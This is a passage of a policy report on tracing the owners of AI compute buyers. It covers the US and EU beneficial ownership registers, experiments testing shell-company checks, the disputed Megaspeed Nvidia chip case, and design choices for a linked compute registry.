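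Even at full strength, the register would have left out most of the important AI companies. Fennel, the invented cloud provider with $250 million in revenue, would have been exempt if it had an American office and 21 employees there. Osier, the holding company above it, has no staff, so it would have had to name Vera Lind if it was formed in the United States or registered to do business there. The Act would have been most useful for tracing ownership through companies like Osier.

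### How the duty to file ended

Filing began on 1 January 2024, and existing companies had a year to comply. Small-business groups sued, arguing that Congress had no power to demand the information and that the demand was an unreasonable search. On 3 December 2024, four weeks before the deadline, a federal court in Texas blocked the Act nationwide. A second Texas court issued a similar order in January 2025. The Supreme Court suspended the first order later that month, and the second court suspended its own order on 18 February.

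FinCEN then set a new deadline of 21 March 2025. But on 2 March, the Treasury announced it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or companies. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), an interim rule that took effect on 26 March, exempted them from filing. A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026.

Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to file, and they need not name owners who are US persons. Bisanz and colleagues estimate that there are about 20,000 such companies, fewer than one in a thousand of those the original rule covered.

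The Act suffered early defeats in court, but in December 2025 a federal appeals court held that Congress had the power to pass it and that it did not, on its face, violate the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Act, as MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026) reported. One small-business group had asked the justices to strike the Act down so that a future administration could not apply it to American companies again, according to Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*.

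The Act is still law. The Treasury, not Congress or the courts, ended the reporting, using a clause that lets its Secretary exempt any "class of entities" whose reports would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to national security and law enforcement. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security have to agree in writing, and both did. A president's appointees can therefore remove almost every company from the register.

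### The dispute over cost

The government's main reason was the burden on small firms. FinCEN had estimated that the first reports would cost companies $21.7 billion in labour, or just under $700 each, and it expected the exemption to save about $9 billion a year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that the duty burdened "millions of law-abiding business owners". FinCEN added that foreign companies posed a greater risk and that banks would still ask business customers who owned them.

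A coalition of 26 states had opposed the Act for another reason. It objected to federal control over a matter that states had traditionally handled (West Virginia Attorney General, *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses*).

Critics reply that the exemption covers the companies that criminals use. FACT Coalition's *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury’s Rule Rolling Back Protections*, a statement from a group that campaigns against financial secrecy, argues that foreign criminals commonly work through companies formed in the United States. It quotes the head of the national district attorneys' association, who said the change made it significantly harder for prosecutors to tell bad actors from legitimate businesses. It also cites the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, which concluded that such a broad exemption called for steps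 against the abuse of domestic shell companies.

International assessors have since taken a similar view. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, had raised one of its ratings of the United States in 2024 because of the Act. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that after a visit in March 2026, when the interim exemption was a year old, FATF rated American ownership transparency "Low" and placed the country under closer monitoring.

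The cost estimates are detailed, but nobody has measured the benefits properly. FinCEN admitted in 2025 that it had not yet done the analysis needed to estimate the value of the lost reports. The register had been running for little more than a year, and many companies had never filed, so there was little chance to learn how many cases it would help solve. The burden on small firms was real, but the claim about foreign risk is much weaker, because the rule depends on where a company was formed and a foreign owner can easily form one in Delaware.

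### Deleting the reports already filed

FinCEN estimates that companies had already incurred roughly $9 billion, or about 40 percent of the first year's costs, when the interim rule took effect. It now plans to delete most of the information those companies filed. It will search the database once and remove American companies and US persons. Information filed after 10 February 2027 will stay, even if it concerns a US person.

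FinCEN will identify US persons partly by the document they supplied, such as a US passport or a state driver's licence, according to McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026). Foreign students and temporary workers can hold a state licence too, so FinCEN may also delete the records of some foreign owners whom the rule still requires companies to report.

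On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn both rules and stop the deletion. The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026) explains that the states call the exemption a repeal of the Act by rulemaking, while the Treasury replies that the Act lets the Secretary exempt classes of companies. The states also argue that deletion would break federal rules on keeping records. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting reports. If the states win, American companies may have to file again, but the court could not restore any deleted reports.

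### An American company that buys chips

A company formed in the United States that buys or rents AI chips no longer has to report its owners to the federal register, regardless of the order's size or where the owners live. If Osier were an Irish company registered to do business in New York, it would have to name Lind, provided she was not a US person, but as a Delaware company it would not have to file at all.

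Officials can still look for the owner in bank files. FinCEN's 2016 customer due diligence rule requires banks to identify the owners of companies that open accounts, and these records are now the main source of ownership information on American companies, according to Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement*. But an official has to know which bank to ask, and the bank's information may be years out of date. An order from February 2026 lets a bank limit its checks to a customer's first account, unless it has reason to doubt the earlier information or its own risk procedures require another check. FinCEN also plans to revise the 2016 rule.

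The banks have lost out too, because they had hoped that the federal database would help with their own customer checks, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*. When an American customer fills in a form about its owners, a chip seller likewise has no federal filing to compare it with. New York's disclosure statement will help only with the largest developers.

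### How Europe opened its registers and closed them again

EU countries have had to keep registers of beneficial owners since a 2015 directive. At first, the public could see an entry only by showing a "legitimate interest", as Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) explains. A second directive, in 2018, dropped that condition for entries about companies. Anyone could then learn an owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality and country of residence, and the nature and size of the owner's beneficial interest.

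Many governments were slow to comply. More than a year after the deadline, nine countries still had no public register, and most of the others charged fees or made users register first, according to Transparency International's *404 beneficial owner not found*.

The challenge came from Luxembourg, where the company Sovim and a businessman identified only as WM had asked the national register to hide their details from the public. WM said publication exposed his family to risks such as kidnapping and blackmail. The register refused, and a Luxembourg court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the 2018 rule was valid.

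On 22 November 2022 the Court struck down public access to the registers. It found that this access seriously intruded on privacy, because anyone could use the registers to build a picture of a person's wealth and investments, and once strangers had copied the data, the person could do little to prevent its misuse. The Court accepted that open registers might help fight money laundering, and that this aim could justify even a serious intrusion.

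But the intrusion also had to be strictly necessary, and the rule failed that test. Fighting money laundering is mainly the job of public authorities and of banks and similar firms, which already had access. Journalists and campaign groups working on the subject had a legitimate interest and could get access on that ground. The European Commission had argued that "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the Court held that this did not justify giving everyone access.

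Within days of the judgment, several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, closed their registers to the public. The duty to file did not change, and officials kept their access.

### Access in 2026

The EU's 2024 package of anti-money-laundering laws includes a directive that gives people with a legitimate interest access to beneficial ownership registers. It presumes that journalists, campaign groups and academics have such an interest if their work concerns money laundering or the crimes behind it. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* notes that these groups should get general access, instead of having to justify each search.

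The first deadline for this was July 2025, and that September the Commission warned 11 countries for missing it (Law360, 2025). In December 2025, the Czech Republic closed its register to the public entirely until it could put the new system in place. Estonia, which had been more open, restricted single searches and automated queries from 10 July 2026 (e-Business Register, *Change in access to beneficial ownership data from 10 July 2026*). Since 10 November, registers have had 12 working days to answer a request (Kyckr, *EU UBO register access 6AMLD guide 2026*).

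Registers have not always been open to people with a legal right to use them. Kyckr's *EU UBO register access for obliged entities 2025*, a count by a company that sells register data, found that 23 of the 27 EU countries had made access lawful for people with a legitimate interest. Only 12 of the registers (44.4 percent) were actually open to journalists, researchers and regulated firms from outside the EU. The count predates the July 2026 deadline, so the number may have risen since.

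The links between national registers matter more to officials. The 2018 directive required countries to connect their registers through a central European platform, and the new package keeps that plan. Companies in the EU's business registers already have a European identifier, which combines country and register codes with the company's registration number, so an official can follow a company from one country's register to another's without comparing names. People have no such European number, so an official would still have to match entries for a Vera Lind in Dublin and a Vera Lind in Luxembourg by date of birth and other details.

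From July 2027 the registers will also share one definition of an owner. Baker McKenzie's *European Union new UBO rules come into force* (2026) describes an ownership test of 25 percent or more, which may fall to 15 percent in high-risk sectors, alongside a separate test of control. Until then, a search across borders can combine entries based on different national rules. The platform also can't show an owner whom a national register hasn't recorded.

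### Who must file and who may look

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What shrank | The number of companies that must file, from about 32 million to about 20,000 | The number of people who may read the filings |
| Who decided | The Treasury, using an exemption clause | The EU Court of Justice |
| What officials can find about a domestic company | No current filing, and soon no old one | Its owners, as filed |
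| What a journalist can find | Nothing, as before | The owners, if the register accepts the request |
| What could reverse it | A court, Congress or a later Treasury Secretary | A new judgment or a change to the EU's charter of rights |

For an AI registry, the American setback is more serious than the European one, because regulators can still use records that are closed to the public, but they have nothing to use if nobody files. The Court objected to giving an unlimited number of strangers access, so a confidential registry of developers and compute buyers would probably survive that objection. A public list of the individuals who own AI companies would be harder to defend in the EU, because a government would have to show why publication was strictly necessary.

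The argument about burden would be much weaker against a registry of a few large companies. FinCEN's highest estimate of the cost of a first report, for a company with complicated ownership, was about $2,600, which would be a small expense for a company renting thousands of chips. At that rate, first reports from 2,000 large compute customers would cost $5.2 million in total, roughly one four-thousandth of the original estimate for all American businesses.

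That advantage depends on keeping the number of filers small. At the export-control threshold of about 760 H100 chips, some customers will be start-ups with a handful of staff. To catch groups that split their rentals among subsidiaries, the registry would also have to cover smaller rentals and more companies, and the complaints about small business would return. Large companies can also have small companies as owners. A developer could name Osier in its filing, as the law required, but without a general register of American owners, an official would have no independent way to check Osier's own answer.

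The officials in charge of a registry could weaken it even if it were small. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill on AI developers, an Under Secretary of Commerce could empty the register by raising its thresholds without a vote in Congress, although a court might object. The reporting duty that President Biden imposed was even easier to remove, because it rested on an executive order that his successor could revoke on his first day. A registry would last longer if Congress wrote the thresholds into the law, allowed exemptions only for named companies with published reasons, and set a minimum period for keeping every filing.

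The European problem would return if chip sellers and cloud companies also needed to read the registry. Banks can consult Europe's ownership registers because anti-money-laundering law lists them among the firms that must check their customers. The law does not list compute providers as such, and a provider checking a customer to comply with US export law might not have what a European register considers a legitimate interest. Estonia's restrictions would also prevent the provider from automating these checks without the finance ministry's authorisation.

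## How do shell companies defeat ownership checks?

When no government register names a company's owners, the agents that set it up, the bank that holds its money, and the suppliers that sell or rent it chips have to check who owns it. Researchers have tested agents and banks by posing as customers. These tests are better evidence than court cases, which cover only the owners whom investigators caught. The evidence on chip sellers comes from a handful of disputed cases.

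### An experiment with invented customers

For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries. They posed as 21 consultants who each wanted to lower his taxes, limit his liability and keep his business confidential. Most of the consultants asked which identity documents the firm would need.

International standards against money laundering require that authorities be able to find a company's real, or beneficial, owner. At the time of the study, almost no company registers recorded beneficial owners, so in practice authorities depended on the firm that set up the company to identify them. A firm's reply counted as fully compliant only if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, usually a passport. Asking for a plain scan counted as partial compliance.

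Each firm received a randomly assigned version of the email. In the ordinary version, the consultant came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan and advised on government purchasing, a field known for bribery. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. In other versions, he quoted the international rule, mentioned penalties for breaking it, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

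Of the firms that replied, 22 percent asked for no identity document, and 48 percent asked for either nothing or something weaker than a certified copy. Only about a quarter required a certified copy, going by the totals in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022). The rest refused the business.

The table gives the results for the international sample, which included only 63 American firms. The percentages are shares of all emails, including those that got no answer.

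| Version of the email | No document | Weaker proof | Certified copy | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Quoted the rule | 9.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Mentioned penalties | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
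| Offered extra payment | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

Under the same rules, firms are supposed to check risky customers more closely. But the consultant with the obvious corruption risk was as likely as the ordinary one to get an offer with no questions about identity, and less likely to be asked for a certified copy. Emails in the terrorism version were less likely to get an untraceable company, but about one in 18 still did.

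Some firms may have stayed silent as a polite way to refuse. To test this, the researchers sent a harmless enquiry to the firms that had never replied, and 91 percent of the international ones ignored that too. Most silence therefore had nothing to do with suspicion. But firms received their versions of the original enquiry at random, and the terrorism version went unanswered 13 percentage points more often, so that difference must mostly reflect firms that saw the risk and didn't answer.

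Quoting the rule made no clear difference, which suggests that ignorance of it was not the main problem. Offering extra money cut demands for a certified copy by a quarter. It also seemed to reduce offers that required no documents, but that drop was small enough to be due to chance.

American firms did much worse than those in the international sample. In a separate sample of 1,722 American firms, only ten asked for a certified document, and 41.5 percent of those that replied asked for nothing, against 16.5 percent internationally. When one version of the email mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, enforces disclosure, the share of emails that drew an offer with no documents fell from 11.1 to 7.6 percent. Warnings about FATF had no comparable effect abroad, so firms seem to respond to an authority that could audit them.

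Despite their reputation, tax havens enforced the document rules better than other countries. A customer would have had to ask about 25 firms in tax havens to get one offer without documents, compared with 12 in developing countries and eight in rich ones. Findley and colleagues conclude that rich countries were unwilling to enforce the rules, since poorer ones managed it. A compute registry that questioned Caribbean companies but accepted American and British ones without checks would overlook the rich countries, where it was easiest to get a company without documents.

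The experiment has limits. The researchers never bought a company, so some firms might have asked for identity documents before completing an order. They found the firms through web searches because many countries keep no list of them. The results measure how easy it was to get an untraceable company in 2010 and 2011, not how many criminals wanted one, and most shell companies serve lawful purposes.

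### The same test ten years later

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. Offers that required no documents rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of emails, and demands for a certified copy fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Refusals also rose, from 10.5 to 14.5 percent.

There is no sign that checks improved over a decade in which governments wrote many new rules about beneficial owners. We can't conclude that they got worse, because the two rounds covered different groups of firms. The second search was more thorough, and some firms had closed while others had opened. Findley and colleagues also compared the first-round results with a score for how strict each country's laws were in 2010. Countries with stricter laws did better on average, but the score accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation between countries. In the United States, practice fell unusually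 far short of the law.

Banks might be expected to do better, since regulators watch them more closely. For *Banking bad* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies and asked internationally connected banks around the world for accounts. According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), there were 12 companies, some from tax havens such as the British Virgin Islands and others from countries with a high risk of corruption, such as Papua New Guinea.

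Across thousands of emails, the banks barely distinguished, if at all, between risky and harmless companies, or between customers who offered more money and those who offered less. Findley and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that staff habitually follow the same script for everyone. This is a problem for American officials, who now depend mainly on bank files to learn who owns a domestic company.

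A formation agent may earn a few hundred dollars from a customer, while an order for a thousand advanced chips is worth tens of millions. A chip seller can therefore easily afford to visit the buyer's office and examine its accounts, but it would also lose far more by turning the buyer away.

### What owners did when a register opened

If owners value secrecy, they should change their behaviour when a government takes it away. Britain's register of foreign companies that own property let researchers test this.

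Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2025), in *The End of Londongrad*, compared purchases by companies from 53 tax havens with purchases by companies from other foreign places, before and after February 2022, when the British government revived its plan for the register. The two groups had followed similar trends for two years. Then purchases from the havens fell away:

- The chance that a given haven's companies bought anything in a given month fell by 5.7 percentage points.
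- The average haven's companies bought 3.6 fewer properties a month, worth about £4.8 million.
- Over the period to the end of 2023, this comes to roughly £5.6 billion in lost purchases.

The last figure depends heavily on what happened in five places, including Jersey, Guernsey and the British Virgin Islands, which account for about 80 percent of the value of purchases. Without them, the estimate drops to £550 million, but there is still a decline.

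Most existing owners kept their property. The number of properties held through havens fell by about 5 percent relative to the comparison group, and there was no rush to sell. The law had provided for such a rush by requiring owners to register before selling.

The war in Ukraine could also explain the decline, since it began in the same month and brought sanctions against rich Russians. To test this, the researchers removed the havens most popular with Russians one at a time. On most measures, they could remove between ten and 13 before the effect was no longer statistically reliable. Purchases also kept falling after the register opened in August 2022. Sanctions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline, though no statistical test can fully separate the effects of two events that happened within days of each other.

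Some buyers might have switched to British shell companies. Collin and colleagues checked whether British companies with warning signs, such as a mass-registration address, made more purchases in areas that offshore buyers had favoured. They found no consistent shift, but the test would miss a buyer whose new company showed none of these signs.

Other buyers may have registered without revealing much. Among companies from havens, 73 percent of filings led to a named person or a British company, against 66 percent among companies from elsewhere. When the researchers set aside suspected nominees and people who appeared only behind a trust firm, the figure for havens fell to 42 percent, while the other barely moved. The true figure for havens is probably between 42 and 73 percent, because the crude test for nominees covered anyone with an address in a haven, including people who really live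 in Jersey. Even so, an official who ranked filings by completeness would have wrongly placed more trust in those from havens.

This evidence doesn't show how much dirty money the register kept out, because the land records name companies and not the people behind them. A buyer the register deterred might have been a corrupt official or a celebrity who wanted privacy.

Earlier changes in disclosure rules also led owners to switch jurisdictions. Johannesen, Miethe and Weishaar (2024), in *Homes Incorporated*, found that both tax and disclosure rules shape offshore ownership of British homes. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre, summarises the result as a migration towards places with low taxes and little transparency. Owners can also change what they hold. Collin and colleagues cite an estimate by Bomare and Le Guern Herry that up to $45 billion went into British property between 2013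 and 2016 to escape new reporting rules that covered foreign bank accounts but not buildings. A registry that recorded chip purchases but not rentals would encourage a similar shift from buying chips to renting them.

Publicity may matter too. An American programme that began in Manhattan and Miami in 2016 required companies buying expensive homes with cash to report their owners confidentially to the Treasury. The same three researchers had earlier found no effect on purchases. They suspect that buyers feared journalists reading the British register more than officials reading the American filings, though they could not test this. If they are right, a confidential compute registry would frighten owners less than Britain's public one, and its deterrent would have to come from officials reading the filings and stopping sales.

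### Megaspeed's owners on paper

In the largest disputed case in the chip trade, US officials suspect Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, of helping to move restricted Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies the allegation, and nobody has proved it.

Megaspeed's corporate history comes from Singapore's company records, as described in a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), and in Liang's Straits Times article, *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (2026).

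| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The company begins as 7Road International |
| March 2023 | It becomes Megaspeed International, and its shares pass to Huang Le Limited |
| October 2023 | Swiftdata, a new Singapore company, comes into existence |
| November 2023 | Swiftdata becomes Megaspeed's only shareholder, and Megaspeed gets a new director |
| April 2026 | Swiftdata moves its registered address |

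The company therefore had three owners in one year. Liang quotes Bloomberg, which called it a "once-obscure spinoff of a Chinese gaming enterprise". Ganguly (2026) reports in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* that corporate records connect it to "historical Chinese state investment".

A "historical" investor, one that no longer holds a stake, does not make a company Chinese in law. The licence test depends on where a company is headquartered at the time of the sale, and on paper Megaspeed and Swiftdata are both in Singapore. A seller that checked only the current entry would have found no reason to seek a licence on that ground.

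Huang Le Limited has the same name as the executive who was Megaspeed's managing director from March to November 2023. That makes a connection likely, but the name is not evidence of who held the company's shares.

It is harder to find out who controls Swiftdata. Singapore requires most companies to report the people who control them to a central register that only public agencies can search. Its investigators may therefore have the names on file, but American export officials and Nvidia would have to ask for them.

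Swiftdata and Megaspeed have the same director and company secretary, and no other listed officers. The two news reports spell the last part of the director's name differently, as Pong and Peng. A program comparing exact names would treat him as two people.

When Liang visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, neighbours said that an interior design firm used the unit. The firm's co-founder said he had worked there for more than four years, had never heard of Swiftdata or Megaspeed, and thought someone had borrowed his address. Swiftdata's company secretary also serves the design firm. Secretaries commonly serve many clients, so this links the two companies' records but doesn't show that they share an owner. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) also describes empty premises.

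A holding company does not need office space, and it can often lawfully use an agent's address. But the visit took a reporter one day, and a supplier with billions of dollars at stake could have afforded a similar visit.

Megaspeed's accounts show that creditors, not its owner, financed nearly all of its growth in 2024. At the end of 2023 the company had assets of $32.9 million and debts of $22.9 million, which left its shareholder with about $10 million. A year later its assets and its debts had both reached almost $3 billion, although it had spent less than $1 million in cash on investments during the year. A company can acquire equipment without paying cash, for instance through leases or supplier credit, and Megaspeed's auditors gave the accounts a clean opinion.

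A perfect ownership register would have named whoever held that $10 million, but not the people who supplied the rest. Their names would have been more useful to anyone trying to find out whose project this was.

### Counting Megaspeed's chips

Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures that Liang cites. Several organisations kept records of these chips, but the records do not match.

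Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that November, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Even if each chip were rated the same as the older B200, together they would total about 630 million TPP, more than 50 times the threshold in the new rule on remote access.

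Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had given US officials a count of Megaspeed's chip purchases through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. Nvidia listed eight data-centre operators it had visited to check on Megaspeed's hardware, but two said they held none of it.

Some of this may have innocent explanations. A server maker could have delivered chips it bought from Nvidia before the ban. An operator may not know who owns its tenants' machines. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, though it gave no number.

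Megaspeed cites inspections in its defence. It said in a statement of 23 December 2025 that there was "no evidence" that it had broken export rules, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), which reproduces part of the statement. Megaspeed also said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites over six months and found no violation. Nvidia likewise says that a 2025 investigation debunked the claims of diversion.

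Inspections are good evidence if the inspectors know how many chips to expect. An inspector whose list omits 50,000 chips could find every item on it and still miss a large shipment sent elsewhere. The public reports don't establish which list the inspectors used, so the inspections and the Bloomberg count could both be accurate.

The US and Singapore are still investigating Megaspeed. The US Commerce Department began its inquiry in late 2024 and later passed it to the Justice Department, which is now leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were looking into suspected breaches of Singapore's own laws. Singapore does not enforce other governments' unilateral export controls, according to AsiaOne, so a finding there might concern fraud or false statements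 without settling whether US export controls were violated.

Much of what makes Megaspeed look odd was legal. A company may change its name and owner and borrow nearly everything it spends. Until the rule of November 2026, it could also rent out advanced chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers without a US licence. The alleged offence is sending the chips themselves to China, or deceiving suppliers about where they would go.

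A linked registry would have helped with some of this. Officials could have seen the old name beside the new one, the quick succession of owners, and purchases far too large for a company of that size. If suppliers, customs officers and data centres had all reported serial numbers, anyone who compared the files would have seen the gap of 50,000 chips without needing a newspaper to uncover it. But the registry would have identified the person behind Swiftdata only if that person had filed honestly, and it could not have shown that a chip recorded in Malaysia was physically there.

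### Three other chip cases

Other cases are smaller, and each shows a different gap.

In November 2026, reports emerged that two chip customers in California had Chinese owners. This is legal in itself, because foreigners may own American companies and a sale inside the United States is not an export. Ownership matters if the chips later leave the country or the customer is buying for someone else. The state's company register would have shown that the two businesses existed but not who owned them, and there has been no federal record of their owners since the Treasury ended filings by domestic companies. A linked registry would have shown the owners only if it required American companies to name them.

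Two Chinese companies with approval to buy advanced chips had empty offices. The official record was unusually good because someone had examined the buyers, but it didn't link either company to a place where it could use the chips. An empty office doesn't prove that a company is a shell, since the company may keep its servers in a rented data centre and need few staff elsewhere. A registry entry linking each approval to a specific data centre with enough power for the order would have given officials a site to inspect. Without an inspection, the entry would only have repeated the buyer's claim.

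The server maker Gigabyte used the serial numbers on one server rack to identify the customer in Malaysia that had received it. But a serial number leads only to the last sale the maker knew about. The customer may have resold the rack lawfully, resold it despite promising not to, or had it stolen. A registry that required every holder to report transfers would have let investigators trace the rack to the last honest holder and begin their questions there.

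### The warning signs

The cases have several features in common that an overseer could look for. Every one of them also turns up at honest companies.

| Warning sign | Ordinary explanation | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| New name, new owner and new line of business within a few months | An entrepreneur bought a dormant company | Earlier names and owners, with dates |
| A parent company formed just before it took over | Holding companies are often new | Who paid for the shares |
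| Nobody at the registered office | The company uses an agent's address | A visit, or a lease for working premises |
| Purchases far larger than the owner's investment | Leases, loans or supplier credit | The names of lenders and lessors |
| Supplier, customs and data-centre counts that disagree | Late deliveries, or different ways of counting | Serial numbers in all three records |

CoreWeave, now a large American cloud provider, would have shown some of these warning signs. It began as a cryptocurrency miner under another name, moved into AI, and borrowed billions of dollars to buy Nvidia chips. A rule against all companies with new names and heavy debts would have stopped much of the industry.

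A combination of signs is more useful than a single sign if the signs are independent. Suppose that, among the same 2,000 large compute customers, one sign appears at 60 percent of the 50 with a restricted owner and at 5 percent of the others. An official who investigated every company with that sign would find 30 with restricted owners among about 128, or 24 percent. If a second sign were equally common in each group and independent of the first, both would appear at 18 companies with restricted owners and about five others, so 79 percent of investigations into companies with both signs would find a restricted owner.

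Many signs of a shell company are not independent. One service firm may supply a company's address, secretary and director as a package, so an official who finds all three learns little more than from finding one. An odd address and a mismatch in chip counts come from different sources, so together they deserve much more weight.

Only some of the warning signs appeared early enough for a seller to act on them. By the end of 2023, a seller could have known that Megaspeed had a new name, a parent company about two months old and assets of only $33 million, and could have asked who would pay for a large order and who would use the chips. Swiftdata moved to the design firm's address only in April 2026, long after most of the chips had arrived.

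## How could a linked registry be built, and what speaks against it?

Facts that might have raised questions about Megaspeed were spread across several sources, including Singapore's company register, suppliers' sales files and data centre records. A government that wanted to link such records would first have to decide who must file them.

### Who files, and from what size

The cheapest registry would take filings only from developers. There are few of them, and they know their own models best. But Heim and colleagues warn that AI companies' self-reports may be unreliable because the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. A compute provider can report from its billing records, but these cover only the work a customer does with that provider. A chip seller knows what it delivered and to whom, but little about what happened to the chips afterward.

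Filings from all three would cost more, but an official could check them against one another with simple bookkeeping. For each owner of chips:

chips received − chips sold or scrapped = chips at registered sites

Suppose a reseller reports delivering 30,000 chips to Fennel, the invented cloud provider, while Fennel reports 22,000 at its data centre and no sales. Fennel then has to explain the other 8,000. The reseller is a better check on Fennel than the developer Quillon would be, because Quillon and Fennel have the same owner.

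*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would have chip owners and data-centre operators register their chips and locations with a central regulator, with an update for every sale. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, instead recommends that BIS, the export-control agency, require a notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. BIS could do this under its existing powers, so the notices could begin sooner than a registry that needed a new law.

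Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, asks more of developers, who would regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would verify the reports. Lifland says the main loophole is unmonitored compute, which a company could use for prohibited work. Delivery records from chip sellers would help auditors find this compute.

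The filing threshold determines how much work the office has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests registering data centres that use more than one megawatt, or roughly 1,000 H100 chips. That would cover thousands of sites, perhaps tens of thousands. The export rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, about 760 H100s, is similar. A threshold of 60,000 chips, enough for a frontier training run, would leave the office only a few files to read, but buyers could easily avoid it by splitting their orders.

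Buyers can get around per-company limits cheaply by splitting purchases among several companies. The Diffusion Rule's exception for small quantities allowed each firm about 1,700 H100s a year. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, that allowance is worth $42.5 million, while a smuggler can set up another company online for as little as a few thousand dollars.

The office could make splitting harder by adding up each group's use under its ultimate parent and by asking providers for a one-line report on smaller rentals. Suppose full files began at 12,000,000 TPP per group, and one-line reports at 1,200,000 TPP per customer, or about 76 H100s. Sorrel, the invented Macau group, would then need 13 subsidiaries instead of three to keep its 15,000,000 TPP entirely out of the registry. But the office would also receive many one-line reports on customers of no interest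 to it.

### Numbers for companies, people and chips

A taskforce of more than 50 experts from governments, companies and international bodies recently studied how to connect ownership registers. Its report, Open Ownership's *Connecting ownership data*, suggests identifying companies by their national company or tax numbers and adding the Legal Entity Identifier where one exists.

The Legal Entity Identifier, or LEI, is a 20-character code that works across borders. Competing issuers sell the codes under the supervision of GLEIF, a non-profit foundation. An LEI would suit Sorrel, which has no mainland Chinese company code. But few small companies have an LEI. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) counts about 3.1 million active codes worldwide. About 335,000 of them are American, while the original US ownership rule covered about 32 million companies. A registry could require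 every large compute customer to get an LEI, since the price is trivial compared with that of an order for AI chips.

Holders should renew their LEI every year, when the issuer rechecks their details. The renewal rate was 57.1 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and in China 97.8 percent of codes had lapsed. A lapsed code still identifies the company, but the address and parent company recorded with it may be out of date. In India the renewal rate was 78.5 percent, which LEI Worldwide, a seller of the codes, attributes to the central bank tying them to banking obligations. Compute customers would probably renew too if sellers could not ship to a company with a lapsed code.

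The LEI system also asks for each company's direct and ultimate parent, and 99 percent of holders have answered. For the direct parent, 89 percent reported none, 4 percent named one with an LEI, 4 percent reported one without an LEI, and for 3 percent the information was not public. Most of these answers may be true, because the system counts a company as a parent only if it combines the subsidiary's accounts with its own. It would therefore never list Vera Lind, the investor behind Fennel's holding company, Osier. Even where the parent has an LEI, issuers have fully confirmed only 51.2 percent of the direct relationships. The LEI is good for establishing which company a filing refers to, but a registry would need its own ownership data.

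Giving people unique identifiers is harder. The taskforce suggests combining details such as date of birth and nationality. But in a country with 50 million adults, about 2,000 share any given date of birth, so the office would need names as well. Some registers, now including Britain's, verify each owner's identity and then issue a permanent number. Open Ownership's *Sufficiently detailed beneficial ownership information* says such a number may also help protect privacy.

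Chips already have serial numbers, but anyone can copy a number from a label. Some chips can also prove their identity over a network with a secret key stored inside them, which is much harder to fake. Sellers and data centres should both report the chips' serial numbers and the site's number.

### A common format

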